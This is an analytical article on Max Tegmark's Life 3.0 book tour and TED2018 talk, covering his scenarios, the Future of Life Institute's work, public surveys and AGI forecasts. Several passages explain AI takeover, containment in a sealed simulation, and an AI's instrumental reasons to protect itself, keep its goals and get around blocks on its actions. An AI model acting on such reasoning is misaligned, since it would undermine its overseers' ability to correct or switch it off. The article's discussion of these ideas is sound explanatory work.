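# Max Tegmark's Life 3.0 book tour and TED2018 talk, 2017–2018

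## The book and the institute behind it

*Life 3.0: Being Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* is a popular science book by the physicist Max Tegmark about what happens to people if machines outperform them at every task. It came out in August 2017. Tegmark promoted it for most of a year in lectures, podcasts and interviews, and in April 2018 he gave a TED talk on the same theme, "How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI". He argued throughout that people should decide what future they want from AI and then steer towards it. He was also president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit he had co-founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies towards beneficial uses.

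Tegmark is a Swedish-American professor at MIT who worked mainly on cosmology before he turned to AI in the 2010s. In an interview on FLI's podcast, published as *Transcript* (Davey, 2017), he said that since his teens he had considered the universe and the mind the two greatest mysteries of science. He was also spending so much of his free time on AI through FLI that he thought he might as well work on it in his day job too.

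The book's readers had just seen AI advance quickly. In *When Machines Run Amok*, a Wall Street Journal review, Rose (2017) listed recent advances in face recognition, translation and self-driving cars, after decades in which AI had fallen short of its promise. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google-owned DeepMind, had beaten one of the world's top Go players. Tegmark had been startled earlier, in 2014, when he saw a DeepMind program teach itself the arcade game Breakout. It played hopelessly at first but eventually found a technique that nobody at DeepMind had thought of. The program went on to learn 49 games and beat its human testers at more than half of them.

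### Three stages of life

The book's title comes from Tegmark's classification of living things by how much of their own hardware and software they can design. He explains it in an excerpt that Scientific American published as *Will AI Enable the Third Stage of Life on Earth?* An organism's hardware is its body, and its software is all the knowledge and rules it uses to turn what it senses into action. Tegmark defines life broadly, as a process that can retain its complexity and replicate, to avoid ruling out machines or aliens.

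Life 1.0 designs neither its hardware nor its software. A bacterium swims towards sugar because its DNA contains a rule to change direction if the sugar reading is lower than it was a couple of seconds ago. No bacterium learns this rule, which evolved over many generations.

Tegmark calls people Life 2.0 because evolution built their bodies, but they acquire most of their software after birth, by learning. He puts the information in human DNA at about a gigabyte and the information in the connections of an adult brain at about 100 terabytes. A baby couldn't be born speaking English even in principle, because its DNA doesn't have room for the language. Learning is also faster than evolution. Bacteria may need many generations to evolve resistance to a drug, while a girl who finds out that she has a peanut allergy stops eating peanuts at once.

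Life 3.0 would also redesign its hardware, which nothing alive today can do to any great extent. Tegmark treats the boundaries between stages as somewhat fuzzy, so mice might count as 1.1, and people with pacemakers and artificial knees as 2.1. The first stage arrived about 4 billion years ago and the second about 100,000 years ago. He writes that many researchers think AI may bring about the third in the coming century.

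### Intelligence without biology

That forecast depends on whether a machine can be intelligent at all. Tegmark defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals, which requires neither a brain nor feelings. In Davey's transcript, he points out that someone chased by a heat-seeking missile doesn't care whether the missile is conscious. He does think consciousness matters for other questions, such as whether it would be wrong to switch off a robot.

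Tegmark bases his argument that intelligence doesn't need flesh and blood on what he calls substrate-independence, which he set out in a short essay, *Substrate-Independence* (2017). In his first example, a physicist can calculate how sound fades with distance or bends through a doorway without knowing what air is made of, because the only property of air in the equation is the speed of sound. Computation works the same way. Alan Turing proved that many different machines can perform exactly the same computations, which is why engineers have been able to repeatedly replace computer hardware without rewriting the software. If intelligence is a kind of information processing, it too can run on anything that computes.

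Turing's result only lets Tegmark argue that an artificial mind is possible. It doesn't provide the program for one or show how long it will take to find. Tegmark points out that people built aeroplanes about a century before they built a mechanical bird, an analogy he was still using five years later in a podcast interview, *Max Tegmark on how a 'put-up-or-shut-up' resolution...* (Wiblin and Harris, 2022). Evolution had to make a flyer that could assemble and repair itself and live on very little energy, while engineers could ignore those constraints. He expects the same of minds. This is a reasonable hunch, and he presents it as one in the book ("I suspect"). He also told the FLI podcast that leading researchers totally disagreed about timing, with guesses that ran from decades to never.

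Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human ability at all intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is general intelligence far beyond the human level. Tool AI is powerful AI that its makers build for particular uses and keep short of AGI.

### The intelligence explosion and the tale of Prometheus

The argument that AGI would lead to superintelligence goes back to the British mathematician Irving Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual task. A machine better than people at every such task would therefore be better at designing machines, and its successor would be better still. An intelligence explosion is the rapid rise in AI ability that would follow if AI systems took over from people the work of improving AI. *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, a sceptical review on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes a passage in which Tegmark places the tipping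 point at the moment when machines become able to design AI.

Tegmark opens *Life 3.0* with a short story, which Nautilus reprinted as *The Last Invention of Man*. In it, a secretive group inside a technology company, the Omega Team, has built an AI nicknamed Prometheus. It is mediocre at most things, but the team has focused on making it good at programming AI systems. They launch it at nine on a Friday morning. By ten it has redesigned itself once and is still worse at the job than they are. By two in the afternoon the fifth version has far exceeded their benchmarks, and that night they put the tenth to work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Their money doubles every eight hours, or grows about 9 percent an hour, until they are making a million dollars a day and go no higher for fear of attracting attention.

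Prometheus learns to read and write that same Friday, and reads all of Wikipedia and a few million books. On Sunday night the team watches Prometheus's first animated film. Three months after the team launches a streaming service, it takes in more than $100 million a day.

The Omegas take longer to gain world power. They add news channels within a year of the launch and spend about another year winning viewers' trust before they start trying to persuade them. Parties with an agenda of democracy, tax cuts and open borders then win election after election, and an international charity that the Omegas control gradually takes over the work of governments. The stages of the story lengthen from hours to days to months to more than two years, and the slow ones depend on engineers learning new methods and voters changing their minds.

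Prometheus never escapes. The team keeps it off the internet and runs its code inside a sealed simulated computer. They even give up the lucrative computer game market because they couldn't seal the games. People take over the world with the machine's help, and the story ends without revealing what they plan to do with it. Tegmark doesn't offer the story as a forecast. Later in the book, he writes that two of its features, a takeoff in days and a single winner, are highly controversial, and he considers slower routes with several rivals. Reviewers later criticized both features.

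### Getting a machine to learn, adopt and retain human goals

The Omegas keep Prometheus sealed up because they don't know how its goals will change as it improves. Tegmark treats this as the central technical problem. In *Friendly AI* (2017), an excerpt that FLI published on its website, he writes that "the real risk with AGI isn't malice but competence". A superintelligence would by definition be very good at reaching its goals, so people would be in trouble if its goals didn't match theirs. Value alignment means making an AI system's goals agree with those of people. Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for a superintelligence that treats people well because its goals are aligned with theirs, and the term dates back at least to his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). Tegmark divides the task of building one into three parts.

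The machine must first learn our goals, but people leave most of what they want unsaid. If a passenger tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as fast as possible and the car takes the request literally, the passenger will arrive sick and chased by helicopters. One approach, inverse reinforcement learning, has the machine infer people's goals from what they do. A single case is rarely enough, since a firefighter who runs into a burning house and comes out with a baby might have wanted to save the baby or to get warm. The hope is that thousands of cases would narrow down the possibilities.

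Once an AI understands human goals, it must also adopt them. Tegmark's example is that a reader can understand the goals of their least favourite politician without sharing them. Timing makes this step difficult, because an AI is too limited to understand human goals early on, and later it may be too powerful to let anyone change the goals it has. Children spend years between these stages, but an AI in an intelligence explosion might spend only days or hours. A slower takeoff would make this part of the problem easier, so a reader who doubts the Prometheus timetable can also expect a longer window for changing the AI's goals. Some researchers hope to avoid the problem through "corrigibility", which means building an AI that doesn't mind if people switch it off and edit its goals.

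Tegmark calls retaining the goals the thorniest part. In 2008 the physicist and AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal leads to the same few subgoals. Tegmark illustrates this with a game in which a robot has to save sheep from a wolf. The robot can't save more sheep if it gets blown up, so it has reason to protect itself. It does better with a speed potion and a gun, so it also has reason to gather resources. By the same logic, an AI should guard its original goal, because it would save fewer sheep if its goal changed. If that's right, an AI that starts with friendly goals will keep them.

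Tegmark doubts that an AI would keep its original goal, because as it improves its picture of the world, it may find that the goal makes no sense. For example, an AI told to get as many souls as possible into heaven might discover that there are no souls. An AI may also come to understand its goal and find a way around it, as people understand the reproductive drive their genes gave them and get around it with birth control. These analogies with humans, whom nobody designed to keep a fixed goal, don't show that a designed machine would change its goal. But if it did, Omohundro's other subgoals would still apply, since nearly any new goal would also give the machine reasons to stay switched on and acquire resources. Tegmark concludes that nobody yet knows how to build an AI guaranteed to keep human-friendly goals, or whether it can be done.

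Even a full solution to the technical questions would leave open whose goals the machine should have. On the FLI podcast, Tegmark asked whether they should be Donald Trump's, Hillary Clinton's or those of ISIS. He thinks this question, like the technical ones, needs an answer before anyone builds a superintelligence.

### Twelve futures and no favourite

The fifth chapter describes 12 possible futures, and Conn (2017) summarized each in a sentence or two in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*. In the "libertarian utopia", people, cyborgs and superintelligences live together peacefully because they all respect property rights. A "protector god" looks after human happiness but intervenes so discreetly that many people doubt it exists. In the "enslaved god" scenario, people confine a superintelligence and use its inventions for good or ill, which is roughly where the Omegas end up. Under "descendants",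 AIs replace humanity, but gently enough that the last people feel like proud parents. In "1984", no superintelligence ever appears because a human surveillance state has banned the research.

Tegmark doesn't choose among the futures. He compares the exercise to career advice. If a student can only list the accidents and illnesses that might happen to her, he can't help her plan. He thinks societies talk about AI in much the same way and need a goal to aim for. But he doesn't believe that people who know how to build AI have any special knowledge of what makes a good life, so he told the podcast that he had no answers to give, "nor should I". He directed readers to ageofai.org to give their own. When the interviewer asked whether some of the futures were more likely than others, he gave no odds and talked about what to work on first, beginning with jobs and autonomous weapons.

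### The institute's agenda, 2014 to 2018

Tegmark did have answers to those nearer questions, and an organisation to promote them. Tegmark (2017) begins the book with a fictional story, "The Tale of the Omega Team", and ends it with an epilogue about a real group, "The Tale of the FLI Team". He and his colleagues founded FLI in March 2014, after a first brainstorming meeting at his house. They reasoned that people had always made technology safe by learning from mistakes, as when they invented the fire extinguisher after discovering fire. A first mistake with nuclear weapons or superintelligence, however, might leave no chance to learn from it.

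FLI held its first big AI conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and circulated an open letter on AI safety there, which Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk signed. Musk gave the institute $10 million that year for research into the ethical, legal and economic effects of AI, according to Wiggers (2018), in *Physicist Max Tegmark on the promise and pitfalls of artificial intelligence*. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute* puts FLI's first round of AI safety research grants at about $7 million.

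Also in 2015, Tegmark helped gather signatures for a letter against lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without a human decision. More than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed it, along with over 17,000 other people. The letter argued in part that such weapons would become cheap because they need no rare materials, and that terrorists and warlords would eventually buy them on the black market.

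A second conference followed in January 2017 at Asilomar in California. According to CSER (2017), a Cambridge research centre that took part, the conference's main product was the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 principles for beneficial AI. One is that teams developing AI should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety. Tegmark later built part of his TED talk on three others. By the end of 2017, 1,273 AI researchers had signed the principles, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018).

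The campaign against autonomous weapons ran alongside the book tour. In August 2017, the month the book was published, the founders and chief executives of about 100 AI and robotics companies called on the United Nations to ban such weapons, as Kumar (2017) reported in *FLI August, 2017 Newsletter*. In November FLI released *Slaughterbots*, a short film made with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which swarms of tiny drones use face recognition to find and kill political opponents. Tegmark had described bumblebee-sized killer drones in the book. The institute's annual report put the film's audience in the tens of millions. In the 2022 interview with Wiblin and Harris, Tegmark mentioned only "over a million views", so the larger figure may combine views of many copies on different sites.

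In 2018 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) ran a second grants competition, specifically on AGI safety. Its *2018 Annual Report* (2019) records that 181 teams requested a total of $47 million. FLI awarded the $2 million it had available to 10 teams. That August, the California legislature unanimously endorsed the Asilomar principles.

At one of the main international AI conferences in July 2018, three months after his TED talk, Tegmark announced the institute's next step on weapons, a pledge to take no part in developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons. More than 160 companies and groups and 2,400 individuals backed it at the outset, according to Common Dreams' *Global AI Experts sign agreement aimed at avoiding dangers of artificial intelligence* (2018). By the end of the year, the totals were 244 companies and groups and 3,187 individuals. The pledge also urged governments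 to outlaw the weapons.

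## The lectures, interviews and online survey

Tegmark started promoting *Life 3.0* four days before it went on sale, on American public radio in Science Friday's *What Would An A.I.-Influenced Society Look Like In 10,000 Years?* (2017). On publication day he appeared on the podcasts of the writer Sam Harris (2017) and FLI. His publisher planned a tour of Boston, Los Angeles, New York, San Francisco and Seattle, according to Knopf Doubleday's *Media Center* (2017).

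Most of the people who came to hear Tegmark had sought out a science talk. His talk at the Commonwealth Club, a public affairs forum in San Francisco, sold out, and the club streamed it live (*Being Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*). In England he gave a lecture for the University of Cambridge's CSER (*Life 3.0*, 2017), and two days later he spoke at Second Home, a London workspace company, where non-members paid £3 (*Max Tegmark*, 2017). The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson moderated his lecture in the planetarium of the American Museum of Natural History (2018). At Arizona State University he gave the annual Beyond lecture and recorded a podcast, Ask Biologist's *Life 3.0*. A consulting firm sponsored his free public lecture in Stockholm, which AlbaNova's *Life 3.0* lists without a date. Two months after his TED talk, Danaylov (2018) posted a 90-minute interview with him,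 *Physicist Max Tegmark on Life 3.0*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 August 2017 | Science Friday radio interview |
| 29 August 2017 | Publication day; FLI and Sam Harris podcasts |
| 26 September 2017 | Commonwealth Club |
| 29 October 2017 | University of Cambridge |
| 31 October 2017 | Second Home, London |
| 8 January 2018 | American Museum of Natural History, New York |
| February 2018 | Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate at the same museum |
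| Early 2018 | Arizona State University |
| 15 June 2018 | Danaylov's podcast, Singularity.FM |

Tegmark often said that everybody had to join the conversation about AI, but he lectured mostly in big cities and university towns. He reached more people online and on the radio. An animated short he made with the YouTube channel MinutePhysics had over 700,000 views by the end of 2017, according to the Future of Life Institute, and one listener called Science Friday from Wagner, South Dakota.

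### Career advice for a civilization

Tegmark gave the fullest account of his argument on the FLI podcast. The interviewer, Ariel Conn, worked for FLI, where Tegmark was president, and she rarely challenged him. Ira Flatow, the host of Science Friday, pushed him harder on some points, as did Lex Fridman, who recorded his Lex Fridman Podcast episode with Tegmark for an MIT course on AGI.

Tegmark's most frequent story was about a student who comes for career advice and can only list disasters. She fears being run over by a tractor in the FLI podcast version, being run over by a truck in the Science Friday version, and being murdered in the Arizona version. Tegmark would rather she said where she wanted to be, so that they could then discuss the dangers on the way. He thinks filmgoers make the same mistake, because almost every film about the future is a dystopia. He told Flatow that people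 who try to run from every danger at once end up paralysed. In Arizona he added that fear polarizes people, while a shared goal such as going to the moon gets them to cooperate.

Unlike the student, who only has to please herself, a society has to choose among the goals of people who want different things. When Flatow asked about this, Tegmark called it a great question and said that it couldn't be left to "tech geeks like me", which doesn't explain how the conversation would reach a decision. People who disagree about the good life can often agree on what to avoid. Thousands of researchers signed FLI's letter against autonomous weapons without first agreeing on a favourite future.

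Todd, a caller from South Dakota, doubted that people should plan the future of AI at all. He thought of AI as humanity's progeny, and said that parents don't try to dictate what the next generation will look like. Tegmark liked the metaphor but replied that parents put so much effort into their children's values because nobody wants to raise a Hitler. The comparison probably makes giving AI good values sound too easy, since children are born with a human nature that their parents didn't have to design.

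Tegmark made a bigger concession to Flatow about jobs. He advised young people to choose work that machines were bad at, such as massage therapy, the priesthood or counselling. Flatow asked whether robots couldn't learn counselling too. Tegmark agreed that they could if AI research achieved its original aim, and said the best-paid human job would then pay about a cent an hour, the price of the electricity a machine would use. His career advice therefore applies only until AGI arrives. After that, he was counting on governments to share out the wealth and on people to find purpose and company without jobs, as children do.

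### Near-term and long-term safety

Conn asked Tegmark about a debate among AI safety researchers over whether to concentrate on near-term or long-term risks. Tegmark thought it would be silly to be so stingy as to fund only one. He argued that the near-term work leads into the long-term work, because nobody can hope to build a trustworthy superintelligence if they can't even build a laptop that doesn't crash. He also argued that somebody has to train and pay the researchers who will take on the hardest questions in 20 years, and that those researchers need concrete problems to work on in the meantime. Some answers might take 30 years to find, so he wanted the work to start well before anyone needed them.

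The argument about people is stronger than the one about laptops. When a laptop crashes, its makers know what it should have done. With a superintelligence, the hard part would be deciding what it should do and getting it to adopt that goal, since a machine could work perfectly reliably and still pursue the wrong one.

### Insurance against a 1 percent risk

Conn also asked why anyone should worry about improbable outcomes. Tegmark didn't think human-level AI was improbable. When FLI polled the participants at Asilomar, the median guess was that it would take some decades. But if someone put the chance at only 1 percent, he would ask them, "Hey, do you have home insurance?" A house has less than a 1 percent chance of catching fire, he said, and people insure it anyway.

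This is a good reply to someone who thinks that a small chance is a reason to do nothing. It's less help in deciding what to do. Home insurance pays the owner after a fire and does nothing to prevent one, and nobody could compensate humanity for its own extinction. AI safety research is more like a smoke alarm, which is only worth buying if it works. Tegmark's 1 percent is also the chance that someone builds human-level AI, and the chance of a disaster must be lower than that unless such an AI would be certain to cause one. On average, a precaution is worth its cost if

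p × q × r × L > C

where p is the chance that someone builds human-level AI, q is the chance that it then causes a catastrophe, r is the share of that risk that the precaution removes, L is the loss and C is the cost of the precaution.

If p is 1 percent, q is 10 percent and r is 1 percent, their product is one in 100,000. These numbers are invented, and nobody has records of past AI catastrophes to replace them with, as an insurer has records of fires. With these numbers, FLI's first round of grants, about $7 million, would have been worthwhile if a catastrophe would cost more than $700 billion, which is less than 1 percent of world economic output in 2017. Human extinction would be far worse, so some cheap research would be worth funding even under quite pessimistic assumptions about how much it helps.

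The argument doesn't hold under every assumption. If researchers start so early that they study the wrong kind of machine, r could be zero, in which case the size of the loss makes no difference. Precautions with large downsides are also harder to justify this way. If governments halted AI development for decades, C would include all the diseases that AI could have cured in the meantime. Tegmark wasn't asking for a halt in 2017. He told Flatow that he didn't think people should try to stop technology, and that he thought stopping it was impossible anyway.

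### The autopilot and the mountain

When Fridman asked whether people could ever agree on values, Tegmark replied that refusing to talk about it was the surest way to fail. He also thought it would be a mistake to wait for complete agreement before putting any values into machines. He said engineers should start with "kindergarten ethics", the values that almost everyone shares.

His main example, which he also used on the FLI podcast, was that no aircraft manufacturer wants its planes to fly into buildings or mountains, yet the September 11 hijackers flew planes into buildings. In 2015 Andreas Lubitz, a suicidal Germanwings pilot, set his autopilot to an altitude far below the mountains ahead and killed everyone on board. The plane's computer had the mountains in its map database, and Tegmark thought a few lines of code would have been enough to make it refuse the setting. He suggested to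 Fridman that the computer could also lock the cockpit door and fly to the nearest airport, and that cars and trucks could refuse to drive into pedestrians. An attacker with enough technical skill might get around such a rule, but most attackers don't have that skill.

This is persuasive in the case of Lubitz, who used the autopilot, but hijackers can fly by hand. To stop them, the computer would have to overrule whoever was at the controls, and an outdated map or faulty sensor might then prevent a legitimate pilot from making an emergency landing.

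The rule is also a weak model for how an advanced AI would get its goals. An autopilot already has numbers for the plane's altitude and the height of the ground, so a programmer can write a rule that compares them. Nobody has a comparable number for whether an action will harm someone. In a system that learns from data, there is also no obvious place to put the rule. Tegmark explained why in the same interview, using the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had taught itself to play chess beautifully. He said that if you ask its makers how it chose a move, they can ultimately show you only big tables of numbers, which won't explain the choice however long you look at them. A programmer can't add a rule about mountains to such a table, or look up whether the system has already learned one.

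Engineers could check the system's actions from outside and block the forbidden ones. But this wouldn't change its goals, and a capable system would have a reason to look for ways around any block that kept it from reaching them. Tegmark wants machines to learn, adopt and retain human goals, and the autopilot does none of these.

He offered the rule only as a starting point, and another of his suggestions to Fridman suits learned systems better. He wanted researchers to turn trained networks into equally capable systems that people could understand and, ideally, prove theorems about. He would trust a self-driving car more if someone had proved that it would never swerve into oncoming traffic than if its makers told him it had trained on a lot of data and never crashed. Somebody would still have to specify exactly what to prove, which is much harder when the goal involves human happiness than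 when it involves oncoming traffic.

### The survey at ageofai.org

Tegmark advised listeners to go to ageofai.org, where they could fill in a survey. In *Superintelligence survey*, Tegmark (2017) asked them when, if ever, AI would outperform people at all intellectual tasks, and whether that would be good. He also asked whether they wanted superintelligence, who should be in control if it arrived, what a future civilization should strive for, whether life should spread into the cosmos, and which of the book's 12 scenarios they preferred.

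Another question was whether they would want an AI helper to be conscious. Fridman found this difficult when Tegmark asked him, so Tegmark told him to imagine an operation. The doctors give him a drug that stops him from moving but leaves him in excruciating pain, and afterwards another that erases his memory of it. Fridman agreed that the experience would matter even though nobody watching could see any difference.

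FLI's last posted count showed that 14,866 people had answered the survey. FLI wrote in its annual report that the survey drew over 50,000 people in 2017. If that figure counts visitors, most of them did not answer. FLI published the results as charts. Tegmark told Conn he hoped she would help him turn the best ideas into "a nice synthesis", and he later used the survey in his TED talk.

The survey was opt-in, so its 14,866 responses may not represent the general public. People found it through the book, Tegmark's interviews or FLI's own publications, including Kumar (2018), in *FLI December, 2017 Newsletter*. In a random sample of that size, chance would put a percentage off by less than one point, 19 times out of 20, but that calculation doesn't apply to an opt-in survey. If people who like reading about superintelligence feel differently about it from everyone else, ten times as many responses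 would only measure those readers' views more precisely.

Rose, in his Wall Street Journal review, objected instead to the site's advertising. He thought the invitation to decide what future people want was "quite noble, if a tad naive", until he found that Tegmark was inviting readers to debate it on a website full of promotional material for the book. The results page ends by encouraging visitors to order a copy. It is reasonable for an author to advertise his book on its companion site, but the advertising makes it even more likely that the respondents were his existing and potential readers.

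In June 2018, while the campaign was still going on, the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford had the polling firm YouGov put a similar question to a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. It asked about machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. *High-level machine intelligence* (Center for the Governance of AI, 2019) reports that 31 percent supported developing them, 27 percent opposed it, and most of the rest were neutral. Men, people with family incomes above $100,000 and people with programming experience were more supportive. Readers of a physicist's book on AI may well have leaned the same way, in which case Tegmark's less representative survey would have overstated the public's enthusiasm.

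### The 2025 poll

In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a poll with a much better sample. The firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 US adults by text message and through an online panel between 29 September and 5 October, and weighted the answers to match the population. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reported that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5 percent wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible, and 73 percent supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI.

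The 64 percent combines the 30 percent of adults who said never in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) with about a third who would accept superhuman AI if it were proven safe. FLI blurred this difference when it used the poll to support its call for a prohibition on superintelligence. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) gave the announcement a headline that ended "as Poll Shows Americans Don't Want It".

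The pollsters also described superhuman AI to respondents and told them that, according to many AI researchers, it might follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. They asked people to rate reasons against developing it, including human extinction, and reasons in favour, such as an end to scarcity. If these ratings came before the question about people's overall position, as they do in the published results, they may have shifted some answers, though it's hard to know in which direction.

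The 2017 survey and this poll differ too much in their respondents and questions to show that people have turned against superintelligence. Tegmark's respondents were volunteers who could answer from any country, while Bryson Gillette sampled American adults. Tegmark asked, "Do you want there to be superintelligent AI?" after reminding people that everything they love about civilization is arguably a product of intelligence, and then mentioning the worry that machines might end up in control. In 2025, Bryson Gillette asked how development should proceed and let people make their approval conditional on safety. Someone could have answered yes in 2017 and been among the 64 percent in 2025 without changing their mind.

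The Oxford survey is a better baseline, because it also sampled American adults. FLI wrote that, to its knowledge, its own poll was the first large public survey specifically about American attitudes to developing AGI and superintelligence, which overlooks the Oxford survey. But the Oxford researchers asked about machines roughly as capable as humans and offered a scale from strong support to strong opposition, with no option to wait for proof of safety. Their 27 percent opposed therefore can't be compared with FLI's 64 percent to show how far opinion moved in seven years.

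## The TED2018 talk and how its claims have held up

Eight months after the book came out, Tegmark condensed its argument into a TED talk, *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI* (Tegmark, 2018). He borrowed the talk's structure from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and FLI, who compares AI to a rocket. The crew needs a powerful engine, but they also have to steer and know where they want to go. Tegmark discussed power, steering and destination in that order.

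### Power: the rising sea

Tegmark asked the audience to picture a landscape of tasks, an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec. The height of the ground represents how hard it is for AI to do a task as well as a person, and the sea level represents what AI can do today, which rises as AI improves. He advised people to avoid careers at the waterfront and asked whether the sea would eventually cover everything, which would be AGI. By this definition, anyone who says there will always be jobs that humans do better is predicting that AGI will never arrive.

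One of Tegmark's examples of AI's growing abilities was AlphaZero, which became the world's best Go player by playing against itself, without drawing on 3,000 years of human play. He was most impressed that it beat the AI researchers who had spent decades handcrafting game-playing software. But other AI researchers designed AlphaZero, so its success doesn't show a machine taking over their work. Go can also be simulated perfectly and has an undisputed winner, which isn't true of most jobs. Programs like this also needed far more practice than people do. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) estimates that AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo, played roughly 100 million games against itself, while the champion Lee Sedol had played about 50,000 games in his life.

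The landscape helps someone choose a career only if they know how high each task stands. In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked machine learning researchers when AI would be able to do various tasks, and some of the forecasts have held up poorly. The researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a shop worker within 6 years. They thought AI would need 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, and 43 years to routinely prove theorems fit for top journals. Ten years after the survey, *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) listed mathematics and research among the abilities that frontier AI had attained.

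The respondents expected their own profession to be automated even later. Depending on the continent where they had studied, they thought automating the job of AI researcher would take 80 to 124 years, compared with 31 to 46 years for surgeons. Yet 1,171 employees of AI companies have signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

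Tegmark told the audience that if AI reached AGI, it would drive most further progress, and an intelligence explosion might follow. But if AI matches people at AI research early, the explosion could start while people are still better at many other tasks. Tegmark allowed for this in the book, where the tipping point comes when machines can design AI, but on stage he made AGI sound like the trigger.

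He called the explosion a "controversial possibility", which was fair. Half of the researchers who answered Grace's question about it thought the argument for an explosion was probably wrong, and 29 percent thought it was probably right. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers, found them still divided.

### When researchers expected AGI

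Tegmark said twice that most AI researchers expected AGI within decades. He acknowledged that some famous ones, such as the roboticist Rodney Brooks, expected it to take hundreds of years. He cited "recent surveys" without naming any. The Grace survey, which FLI helped to fund, is the obvious one to check.

Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. They asked most respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance within 45 years, or by 2061, and a 10 percent chance within nine years. They asked a smaller group when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. That group's forecast gave a 50 percent chance within 122 years, or by 2138.

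The respondents' date for machines being able to do every job was 77 years later than their date for every task. It shouldn't have been later, because a job consists of tasks and a machine that can do every task can do every job. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that the respondents may have imagined people staying on in a few jobs, such as the priesthood, or may not have thought carefully. The priesthood example doesn't fully explain the gap, because the question was whether anyone *could* build a machine to do the job, even if a congregation might still prefer a human. TED's summary of the talk merged the two questions into one claim, that researchers expected AI to outsmart people at "all tasks and jobs within decades".

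Smaller changes in wording also affected the answers. Some people were asked for the year by which they saw a 50 percent chance, while others were asked for the chance they saw by a particular year. Asking for a year produced forecasts about 29 percent shorter, according to the team's regression. Forecasts also differed by where people had studied, at 30 years for Asia and 74 for North America.

Tegmark's claim is still a reasonable reading of the answers about tasks, the question closest to his definition of AGI. An earlier survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), also supports it. Its experts gave a median date of 2040 to 2050, though for machines that only had to do most professions as well as a typical person. But "most AI researchers expect" suggests a settled opinion, and the answers in the later survey were 77 years apart when the question said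 "occupation" instead of "task".

Since 2018, experts have mostly moved their forecasts for general AI to earlier dates. When Grace's team repeated its survey in 2023, respondents gave a 50 percent chance that AI could do all tasks by 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). That was 13 years earlier than in the team's survey the year before. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025).

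The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) was more cautious. The report defined AGI as a system that beats 90 percent of professionals in every mostly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they did, the median date was 2050. Together, these forecasts imply about a 40 percent chance by 2050.

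Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect much faster progress. In November they forecast that, unless companies deliberately slowed down, superhuman AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The forecast relies heavily on an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. They published the forecast quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

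| Forecast made | Forecasters | What they forecast | 50 percent date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2013 | Experts surveyed by Müller and Bostrom | Most professions, at a typical person's level | 2040–2050 |
| 2016 | Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | Every task | 2061 |
| 2016 | Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | Every occupation | 2138 |
| 2023 | Researchers surveyed by Grace's team | Every task | 2047 |
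| 2023 | Researchers surveyed by Grace's team | Every occupation | 2116 |
| June 2025 | Metaculus | First general AI system | 2033 |
| April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Non-physical work, if AGI comes before 2100 | 2050 |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The recent record gives some reason to lean towards the earlier dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected slower progress than happened, while the heads of AI companies had been only a little too optimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel may also have underestimated progress. It predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would reliably complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4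 hours, up from 1.5 hours. METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had closed.

Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, so being right about software tasks is only limited evidence of being right about AGI. But Tegmark's prediction of AGI "within decades", which he had to defend in 2018, would now seem slow to many forecasters.

### Steering: Apollo 11 and the black rhino

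Tegmark described steering as a "wisdom race" between the growing power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it. He repeated FLI's founding argument that people can't rely on learning from mistakes with AGI. When people accuse him of scaremongering, he replies that at MIT they call it safety engineering. He argued that Apollo 11 succeeded because NASA had first thought through everything that could go wrong when you put astronauts on top of explosive fuel tanks.

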